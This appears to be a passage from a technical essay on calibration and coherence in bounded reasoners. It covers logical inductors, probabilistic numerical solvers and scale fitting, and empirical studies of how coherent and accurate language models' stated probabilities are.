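Nobody could have set better prices with the same information, but the reasoner looks badly miscalibrated except on the few days when the share passes through 50%. Each new block is about nine times as large as everything before it, so the share swings between roughly 90% and 10% whenever the parity changes.

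Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner usually wants the plain credence in a sentence. This is a problem for judging her by conditional credences instead, that is, by how confident she was in each sentence given how the earlier ones turned out. Her conditional credences would be near 0 or 1 by the second sentence of a block. But to recover the plain credence in the 30th sentence, she would have to combine more than 500 million of them, one for each way the first 29 could have turned out, and the small errors would swamp the result.

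"Logical Induction" addresses this by checking fewer sentences. Each new sentence is chosen only after there has been time to compute whether the previous one is true. For sentences chosen this way, the bias is guaranteed to converge to 0. This theorem, called unbiasedness from feedback, also applies to the blocks, but digits this remote take so long to compute that the rule skips nearly all of them.

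A betting argument shows why feedback makes the difference. Suppose a trader starts with $1 and, at each chosen sentence, buys a number of shares equal to 5% of its wealth in dollars. Each bet multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.05 × (T − price). Since ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² for small x, after n bets

ln(wealth) ≥ 0.05 × (number of truths − sum of prices) − 0.0025n.

If the truth values exceed the prices by 0.1 on average, the right-hand side is 0.0025n. After 10,000 bets the trader has at least e²⁵ dollars, or about $72 billion. If the average returns to 0.1 infinitely often, the trader's wealth has no upper limit, even though the trader never risked more than its first dollar. A trader who sells can profit from prices that are too high in the same way. But the trader must know its wealth before staking 5% of it, so each bet has to wait for the previous result.

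None of these theorems constrains a finite record. Changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so it could price a thousand sentences at 80 cents and still satisfy every theorem above, even if only 300 of them were true.

### Calibrated to a prior

*Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2020) gives the most careful definition of calibration for solvers, which can also be used as a test. One draws a true answer at random from the prior, generates the data the method would see, runs the method, and records the true answer's percentile in the returned distribution. The method is strongly calibrated if, over many repetitions, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. When the answer has many components, the same must hold for every numerical summary of it in a large class.

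A solver that conditions exactly on its data is calibrated if its problems are drawn from its prior. Given the data, the true answer then has the same distribution as a random draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to fall in each tenth of the posterior probability. The solver that reproduces the trapezoid rule is therefore perfectly calibrated for Brownian paths if its scale s is the scale that generated them.

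A method that ignores its data can also be calibrated. It could answer every integration problem with the prior's mean of 0 and standard deviation of 0.58s, without evaluating anything, and 90% of the resulting intervals would contain the integral of a random path. Cockayne and colleagues conclude that calibration alone cannot justify using a method.

A method can also pass without being Bayesian. Suppose x solves 2x = 6, and the method repeatedly replaces its guess g with g/2 + 1.5. If the starting guess has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one step gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the next gives 2.25 and 0.25. The solution, 3, is three standard deviations above the mean at the start and after every step. In general, the solution stays at the same percentile of the distribution. The method therefore remains calibrated if the starting distribution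 was a fair guess about the solution, but further computing can't correct a starting distribution that was too confident.

Strong calibration can be hard to test, so Cockayne and colleagues also define a weaker kind, which requires only that the returned distributions average to the prior. Some absurd methods meet this requirement. Suppose the unknown has mean 0 and variance 1, and the reasoner observes y, which is the unknown plus independent noise of mean 0 and variance 1. The correct posterior has mean y/2 and variance 1/2. "Mirror Bayes" flips the sign of the observation and reports a mean of −y/2 with the same variance. Its distributions still average to the prior, so it is weakly calibrated, but its 90% intervals contain the truth only about 54% of the time.

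All of this concerns problems drawn at random. If we fix the integrand as x², nothing is random, since the function values contain no noise. A given solver returns the same interval every time, and that interval either contains the true integral, 1/3, or doesn't. Cockayne and colleagues note that statisticians often ask for correct coverage when the unknown is fixed and only the data are random, but no method can be expected to achieve that for every possible unknown.

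Hennig and colleagues illustrated how much calibration depends on drawing the function from the solver's prior. They ran the trapezoid-rule solver on a jagged function sampled from its prior, and its error bars followed the real error closely as the number of points grew. On exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), which is far smoother than a typical sample, the real error shrank much faster than the error bars.

### Fitting the scale to x²

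The usual defence is that a solver can fit its scale s by maximum likelihood, choosing the s that makes the observed values most likely. Many papers on solvers also call this step "calibration", although it does not guarantee that the solver's stated confidence matches its actual error.

For the integral of x² we can work out what the step achieves. With n equal gaps of width 1/n, the Brownian prior makes the changes d₁, …, dₙ across the gaps independent, each with mean 0 and variance s²/n. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of their probability density is

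−(n/2) ln s² − (n/(2s²)) × (d₁² + … + dₙ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = d₁² + … + dₙ². The change of x² across gap i is (2i − 1)/n², and the squares of the first n odd numbers add up to n(4n² − 1)/3, so

s² = (4n² − 1)/(3n³).

The standard deviation of the integral is s/(n√12), and the trapezoid rule's error is 1/(6n²). The standard deviation is therefore √(4n − 1/n) times the error, or almost exactly 2√n times.

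| Gaps (n) | Fitted scale | Standard deviation | Actual error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.0105 | 0.0017 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.00033 | 0.000017 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.0000105 | 0.00000017 | 63 |

The intervals always contain the answer, but they are too wide, and increasingly so as the number of gaps grows. With 100 gaps, the solver's distribution puts only a 4% probability on an error as small as the actual one. A reasoner who keeps going until the standard deviation is below 0.001 will therefore use 49 gaps, although 13 would have brought the actual error below that level.

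The solver models the gentle curve in each gap as a jagged path, so its standard deviation for the area there is about 2n times the actual error. The straight lines overestimate x² in every gap, so the total error is n times the error in one gap. But the solver models the errors as independent and mostly cancelling, so its standard deviation grows only by a factor of √n. The ratio of standard deviation to actual error therefore falls from about 2n for one gap to about 2√n for the whole integral.

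### How overconfident a fitted solver can become

Overconfidence is the more dangerous failure, and fitting the scale limits it to some extent. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, start from a simple identity: the fitted scale equals the norm of the solver's interpolating curve divided by √n. For x² with ten gaps, that is 1.153/√10, or 0.36, as in the table. Combined with the solver's error bound, this gives

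|error| / fitted standard deviation ≤ √n × (norm of the function / norm of the interpolating curve).

As the points fill the interval, the bracket on the right approaches 1. So for any function with a finite norm, the ratio of error to standard deviation grows no faster than √n. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as becoming "slowly" overconfident at worst.

They prove the same limit, up to logarithmic factors, for many functions that are too rough to have a finite norm. The benefit of fitting the scale is easier to see for these functions. Suppose a function of one variable has only one derivative, while the prior's norm requires three. The theory then allows the ratio to grow like n² if the scale is fixed, but only slightly faster than √n if it is fitted. These are upper limits, and the overconfidence did not seem to grow even that fast in the paper's small numerical tests. For smooth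 convex functions such as x², Karvonen and colleagues prove that the solver instead becomes underconfident, at the rate in the table.

The limit on overconfidence is still asymptotic, and it gives little assurance with ten gaps. With s = 1, adding the narrow spike to x² put the correct answer about 17 standard deviations from the estimate. The solver receives the same values with or without the spike, so fitting the scale shrinks the standard deviation to 0.0105 and puts the correct answer 47 standard deviations away. The inequality above still holds because the spike's large norm makes the bracket enormous.

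### Predicting values that are already known

Maximum likelihood does badly on x² because the fitted scale does not reflect how smooth a function is once the function has a slope. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) prove in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* that, for every such function, n times the fitted s² tends to the integral of the squared slope, which is 4/3 for x². The fitted scale therefore falls like 1/√n, whether the function has one derivative or a hundred.

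They compare it with cross-validation, which hides each known value in turn, predicts it from the others, and chooses the scale so that the stated variances match the squared prediction errors on average. For x², the solver predicts each interior value as the average of its two neighbours, which is off by exactly 1/n². The value at x = 1 has only one neighbour, so the solver predicts that neighbour's value and is off by nearly 2/n. This one error dominates the average. Naslidnyk and colleagues therefore propose interior cross-validation, which excludes the predictions at both ends from the average.

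Their theorems cover random functions of varying smoothness, where a Brownian path has smoothness 1/2. Maximum likelihood keeps the stated variance in proportion to the expected squared error for smoothness up to 1, cross-validation up to 3/2, and interior cross-validation up to 2. In simulations with up to 100,000 points and 100 sampled functions of each type, the scale fitted by cross-validation changed at the predicted rates. Fitting can widen or narrow the intervals. On one function rougher than the prior, both standard methods raised s² from 1 to around 4, and on a smoother one, maximum likelihood left the intervals nearly twice as wide as cross-validation did.

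These theorems are about the function's value at a point, but our reasoner needs to estimate an integral. Applying the three formulas to x² gives the following standard deviations for the integral.

| Gaps | Actual error | Maximum likelihood | Cross-validation | Interior cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0105 | 0.0056 | 0.0012 |
| 100 | 0.000017 | 0.00033 | 0.000058 | 0.0000040 |

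Ordinary cross-validation does well here. Its standard deviation is about 3.4 times the error in both rows, and the ratio settles near 3.5. Interior cross-validation has the best guarantee for single values, but it gives too small a standard deviation for the integral. The error is 1.4 standard deviations with 10 gaps and 4.1 with 100, and this ratio keeps growing like √n. At the middle of a gap the same fit is fine, with an error of about 0.4 standard deviations in both rows. The integral does worse because the errors again all have the same sign, whereas the prior implies that they should cancel.

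Solvers for differential equations face the same problem. The ProbNum library of Wenger and colleagues also supports uncertainty calibration for its solvers. One way to fit the scale s is to compare each step's prediction with what the equation requires. For the quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size, the predicted value and slope at time 1 differ by 1. Under the prior, this mismatch has a standard deviation of s/√3, so the most likely scale is √3. The stated standard deviation is then 0.87, about four times the actual error of 0.22. With two steps of half the length, the stated standard deviation is 0.32 and the actual error is 0.06, so the ratio rises to more than five. This equation has a very smooth solution, and a rougher one could lower the ratio instead.

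### When the evaluations give away the answer

BayesCG, a linear solver based on conjugate gradients, is miscalibrated even for problems drawn from its own prior, so miscalibration can have causes other than a badly chosen prior.

The system p = 2, q = 1 shows why. Suppose the prior makes p and q independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Conjugate gradients first combines the equations, weighting each by how far the current guess is from satisfying it. From a guess of zero, the weights are 2 and 1, which gives 2p + q = 5. Conditioning on this gives posterior means of exactly 2 and 1, the solution, but standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.89. Those would be right for someone who had learned only that 2p + q = 5. But the weights are the right-hand sides of the equations, so anyone who knows how the method chose them already knows the solution, and the formula for the posterior leaves that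 information out.

In this example the solver is too cautious, which seems to be typical. *Statistical Properties of the Probabilistic Numeric Linear Solver BayesCG* (2022) says that the posteriors of such solvers tend to be pessimistic, and that earlier fixes mostly rescaled the stated covariance.

A later method measures the error by keeping the solver's estimate at some step, then running conjugate gradients a little longer to see how far the estimate would have moved. If the estimate in one direction was 4 and the extra iterations move it to 6, the method reports 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The overall width is now about right, but *Randomised Postiterations for Calibrated BayesCG* (Vyas, Hegde and Cockayne, 2025) points out that the result is not calibrated, because the error is always exactly one standard deviation in every remaining direction. With 90 directions left, the squared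 errors divided by their stated variances should add up to about 90, varying by about 13 from one problem to the next, but under this method they always add up to exactly 90.

Vyas and colleagues fix this by adding noise. In the example, the new method would take the improved figure of 6, add a random number with a standard deviation of 2, and report the result with a standard deviation of 2. The errors then have exactly the distribution that the method reports. They tested this on random systems with 100 unknowns, using the percentile test with 10,000 simulated problems. The older method's percentiles piled up at both ends, which means the truth fell in the tails too often. The new method's percentiles were evenly spread when the extra iterations continued to a tolerance of 10^-5. When the iterations stopped at 10^-2, the new method was also overconfident because it assigns no uncertainty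 to directions it has not yet explored, but it was less overconfident than the old one.

The method deliberately makes its answer less accurate, and calibration alone does not justify this. The proof of calibration holds for any choice of width, so a method that added far more noise would be just as well calibrated. Vyas and colleagues argue that a width that reflects the actual error can matter more than a slightly better estimate when another calculation uses the result. They tried to infer how easily fluid flows through the middle of a porous block from four noisy measurements, which required solving a system with 475 unknowns for every candidate value. Stopping conjugate gradients early and ignoring the error gave a narrow, off-centre distribution. The randomised method, run to the same final tolerance, gave a wider one with less bias and more probability near the true value. This test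 used a single data set, so it shows that the approach can help but not how often.

Another option is to avoid combinations that depend on the solution. The fixed rule that replaced g with g/2 + 1.5 needs no repair, but such methods usually converge more slowly than conjugate gradients. Vyas and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Hegde, Adil and Cockayne that calibration carries over from the linear solver to the predictions of a computation-aware Gaussian process, so a calibrated solver is useful even to people who never look at its output directly.

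### One question, asked once

Someone who estimates an integral only once cannot be right about it 90% of the time. Calibration can help her only through other questions that resemble hers, so the usefulness of a calibration guarantee depends on which other questions it covers.

A logical inductor has the better collection. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a claim like "prg(32) = 17" belongs to many lists, including "prg(n) = 17" for every n and "prg(32) = n" for every n. Traders can specialise in any of these, so a price that is out of line with any pattern an efficient program can find will eventually attract bets, and nobody has to choose the right list in advance. But the guarantee only covers the long run of each list, and the reasoner can't tell whether day 32 is late enough for it to apply.

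A solver's guarantee applies from the first evaluation, but to functions drawn from its prior. It is useful only if the user's function resembles a typical draw, which the user can partly check. For example, the values of x² rise across all ten gaps between evaluation points. Under the Brownian prior, each change is equally likely to be a rise or a fall, whatever the scale, so the chance of ten rises is 1 in 1,024. The computed values are therefore good evidence that the prior is wrong, although the fitted scale does not reflect this evidence.

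She could also build a collection by running the solver on integrals whose answers she knows. With ten gaps and a fitted scale, the error is 0.20 standard deviations for x³, 0.26 for sin(πx) and 0.09 for eˣ − 1. The root mean square of these is about 0.2, so she might multiply the solver's standard deviation for x² by 0.2. That gives 0.0021, against an actual error of 0.0017, a much closer match than maximum likelihood ever achieved by itself. Three practice problems are too few to rely on, and the factor would be different with 100 gaps. The approach needs no theorem about priors, but it works only if her integral resembles the practice ones. If her function were x² with the spike, the correct answer would be about 240 of these reduced standard deviations from her estimate.

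## What tests of language models show about coherence and accuracy

Large language models are bounded reasoners that will state a probability for almost any claim. Researchers can therefore measure how coherent and accurate those probabilities are, and whether making them more coherent also makes them more accurate. The language models tested are neither logical inductors, which set prices against a list of traders, nor probabilistic solvers, which condition an explicit prior on function values. The results are therefore evidence about the value of coherence and calibration, but they don't favour either logical induction or probabilistic numerics.

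### Betting against a forecaster

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked language models about logically related events in separate queries. They then calculated how much a bettor could earn from the answers whatever happened. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability to a candidate winning an election and 60% to her not winning. The bettor enters a market that starts at these prices and moves them to 44.95% and 55.05%, which add up to 100%. For each price, the market pays the logarithm of the new probability of the actual result divided by the old one. The total profit is

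- if she wins: ln(0.4495/0.50) + ln(0.4495/0.40) ≈ 0.010;
- if she loses: ln(0.5505/0.50) + ln(0.5505/0.60) ≈ 0.010.

(The 0.40 is the chance of winning implied by a 60% chance of not winning.) The bettor is guaranteed to earn about 1 cent, and Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed at that amount or more. Answers of 50% and 51% would earn her only a hundredth of a cent. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 89% and 1% also add up to a total ten points away from 100%, but they would earn her about 6 cents.

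The study tested eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against ten logical rules. Most of the models answered 5,000 groups of linked questions, built from 242 questions on forecasting sites and 1,000 that the researchers generated from news articles. Even o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the checks comparing its forecasts for an event and its negation.

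The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Across the forecasters, the bettor's profit correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 for the site questions and 0.49 for the news questions, so more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation varied by rule. For P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), it was 0.92 for the site questions and 0.71 for the news questions. For an event and its negation, it was 0.60 and −0.36.

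The main confound is that a better model may do better at everything. Error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the figures for consistency.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to enforce consistency with a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and replaced its answer with the price the bettor would have moved to. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rule being enforced, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check.

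Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a similar correlation among fifteen mostly newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They picked 100 combinations of a stock and a date and asked about 14 events involving the next day's return. They measured the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave a 40% probability to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two and sells a third of one on the last gains (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3, or 1.1 cents, whatever the stock does.

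The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models were trained on data from after the dates in question, so memory may have distorted their accuracy scores.

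Wording also had a large effect. When Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant note to the query, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way", GPT-OSS-120B's answers became less coherent. When they asked about all 14 events in a single query, the incoherence almost vanished.

### Current models and hidden causes

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with 1,590 prompts each. In one example, several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt lists how often their past reports were right. From these records one can work out a 25.8% probability that a certain newspaper is careful. The probability that the plant will close is 11.4% if that newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be

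0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate query and compared each model's direct answer about the plant with the sum calculated from its other answers. The places and newspapers had invented names, so the models could not answer from memory.

GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its own sums by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The other models had larger gaps. Potash mostly measures the gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A gap of 0.1 on that scale is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. The average gap in log-odds was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.26 for both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

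An average gap can come from answers that vary with a question's wording or from a consistent bias, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings. GLM's gaps mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them, but Gemini's often kept the same size and sign, so asking again would not help. These estimates rest on 83 cases and are fairly imprecise.

Every question had an exact correct probability, so accuracy could be measured separately from coherence. Within each model, larger gaps tended to occur with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A large gap is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which number to change, because the sum of the parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

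The gaps nearly disappeared on the simpler questions that stated every number, where no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. Those questions are calculations that the models had time to finish, so the result provides little evidence about whether a model's credences are coherent before it finishes a calculation.

### Belief changes that one can predict

A logical inductor's price for a sentence comes to equal the price it expects to have later. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested language models for a related property, that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a belief change from the starting belief alone. They fitted the line

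change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

over many questions, where M is the Martingale Score. If M is 0.1, a claim that starts 50 points higher than another gains, on average, 5 points on it with each step of reasoning. A positive score means that the model tends to become surer of whatever it already leaned towards.

The study used six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and more than 100 questions for each combination of model, prompt and subject. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the scores differed significantly from zero. On forecasting questions, larger scores were associated with worse Brier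 scores.

The study's main weakness is that the probabilities were GPT-4o's readings of the models' reasoning at each step, not numbers the models stated. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that noise in such readings biases the score. Random noise should bias it downwards, because if GPT-4o's first reading happens to be too high, the next will usually be lower, which looks like a change of mind in the opposite direction. So random noise cannot explain the positive scores. But if GPT-4o read cautious opening sentences as closer to 50% than the model's real view, the scores could be positive even if that view never changed.

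The Martingale Score can also be positive when the updating is faultless, because it reflects calibration as well as coherence. Suppose a model gives 70% to a group of claims of which 90% are true, and 30% to a group of which 10% are true. It then learns all the answers and moves each belief to 100% or 0%. The average belief rises by 20 percentage points in the first group and falls by 20 in the second, which gives M = 1, even though the model's only fault was that its first estimates were too cautious. Under the laws of probability, a reasoner must not expect her own beliefs to move in a particular direction, but an observer with better information may still be able to predict the direction.

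In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided using a judge by reading probabilities directly from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had it answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, each time with its earlier answers in view. No new evidence arrives, so the average probability of each option should stay constant. Instead, it drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five independently drawn answers beforehand removed most of the drift, and extra training reduced it without lowering accuracy. However, the unusual instruction to keep answering one question may itself cause some of the early drift.

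### Agreement with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a more specific requirement, because it fixes the size of each change in probability as well as its direction. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models meet it, using sentences such as "My favourite author is", followed by William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. They measured the probability a model gave each name before and after a remark such as "I prefer reading social observers", and the probability it gave that remark coming from a fan of each author. Under Bayes' rule, the remark's two probabilities determine how far the odds between the names should move.

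Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between actual and required changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 for the smallest and largest models in five families. Larger models agreed better with Bayes' rule, and the correlation between agreement and the logarithm of model size was 0.91. But every model's log-odds changed too little. When a model's own probabilities required the log-odds to rise by 1, they typically rose by 0.3 to 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3 to 1.6 instead of the required 2.7. The correlation is unaffected by this kind of shortfall, since a model whose changes were always half the required size would still have a correlation of 1.

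The largest of these models had about 15 billion parameters, and none had been further trained to act as an assistant, so the figures may not apply to current systems. The probabilities also depend on how common a phrase is. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that the probability a model assigns to a string of words may not be the belief it would act on.

Asking for a number does not remove that problem. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared models' internal belief changes during games with the changes they stated. In early rounds, the internal changes agreed with Bayes' rule much better than the stated ones did, but that agreement weakened as the games went on. Incoherent stated probabilities are therefore weak evidence that whatever guides a model's moves is equally incoherent.

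### Confidence about open conjectures

The test most similar to the digits of pi example used unsolved mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies differential equations to curved spaces. The model had to choose conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and state a probability for each. It then tried to prove or disprove them from August 12 to September 1.

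After an audit, 87 problems remained. The model's average stated probability was 62%, and it solved nine of them, or 10%.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Answering 10% every time would have scored 0.093. But the probabilities were informative as a ranking. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time. The 17 problems given at least 75% included four of the nine successes. A mathematician could have used the probabilities to decide which problems to try first, but should not have treated them as accurate.

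Memory is a smaller concern here, because the audit removed eight problems that had been solved before the model gave its probabilities. The list had wrongly described five of those as open. The choice of problems matters more, because asking for 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success may inflate the stated probabilities if the model cannot find that many. It also leaves no data on probabilities below 50%. The model still counts as overconfident, because a calibrated reasoner stays calibrated when she reports only the claims she rates above 50%. Some of the problems had similar solutions, so the nine successes are not fully independent.

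Khaitan and colleagues measured calibration but not coherence, since they had only one number for each problem. That number was the model's estimate of its own chance of success, which is different from its credence that the conjecture is true. Two other studies elicit similar estimates for easier tasks. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) prompts GPT-OSS-120B to estimate, without working out any steps, its chance of solving a mathematical problem. *Blind Spots* (2026) averages five advance estimates for each command-line computing task and compares the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

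A more direct test of logical uncertainty would measure the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers themselves. One could ask it in ten separate queries, without allowing any calculation, for the probability that a distant digit of pi is 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the model is coherent, the ten probabilities should add up to 1, and repeating the questions for many digits would test its calibration. The results on open conjectures and on newspaper records don't settle how current models would do on coherence or calibration in such a test.

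### Whether coherence makes forecasts more accurate

The correlations between coherence and accuracy do not show that a reasoner needs to be coherent to be accurate. A more capable model may be better at both. Potash's comparisons within a single model rule out that explanation, but hard questions could still cause both incoherence and error.

Part of the link between coherence and accuracy is arithmetic. The true probabilities are coherent, so incoherent ones must be at least partly wrong. If a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 45% and 55%, so the total squared distance from the true probabilities is at least 0.005. This minimum is very small, and coherent probabilities can still be badly wrong.

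Better evidence comes from changing the coherence of a set of forecasts and measuring how their accuracy changes. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) did this in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, using GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 forecasting questions from May to July 2026. For each question, another model wrote related ones, such as its negation or a stricter version. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the probabilities in a group and the reasoning behind them, and to revise each probability.

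| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities must add up to 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two methods removed every coherence violation, but both were less accurate than an average of ten runs, which left more than half of the incoherence in place. One of the two methods was also less accurate than the original forecasts. These results count against treating coherence as a goal in itself.

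Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a forecast that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5. The second event implies the first, so at least one number is wrong, but coherence does not determine which. The nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the first number was exactly right and the correction makes it worse. The total squared error still falls, as it must, from 0.04 to 0.025. But a user who cares only about the first question is worse off, and the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions.

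The trained model's gain seems to come mostly from the reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the probabilities, the improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The training also rewarded accuracy directly, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of coherence. Most plausibly, it shows that a contradiction between two forecasts is worth investigating, because the model may have found evidence for one question that it didn't use for the other. Pooling evaluations improved the separate estimates of the integral of x² for much the same reason.
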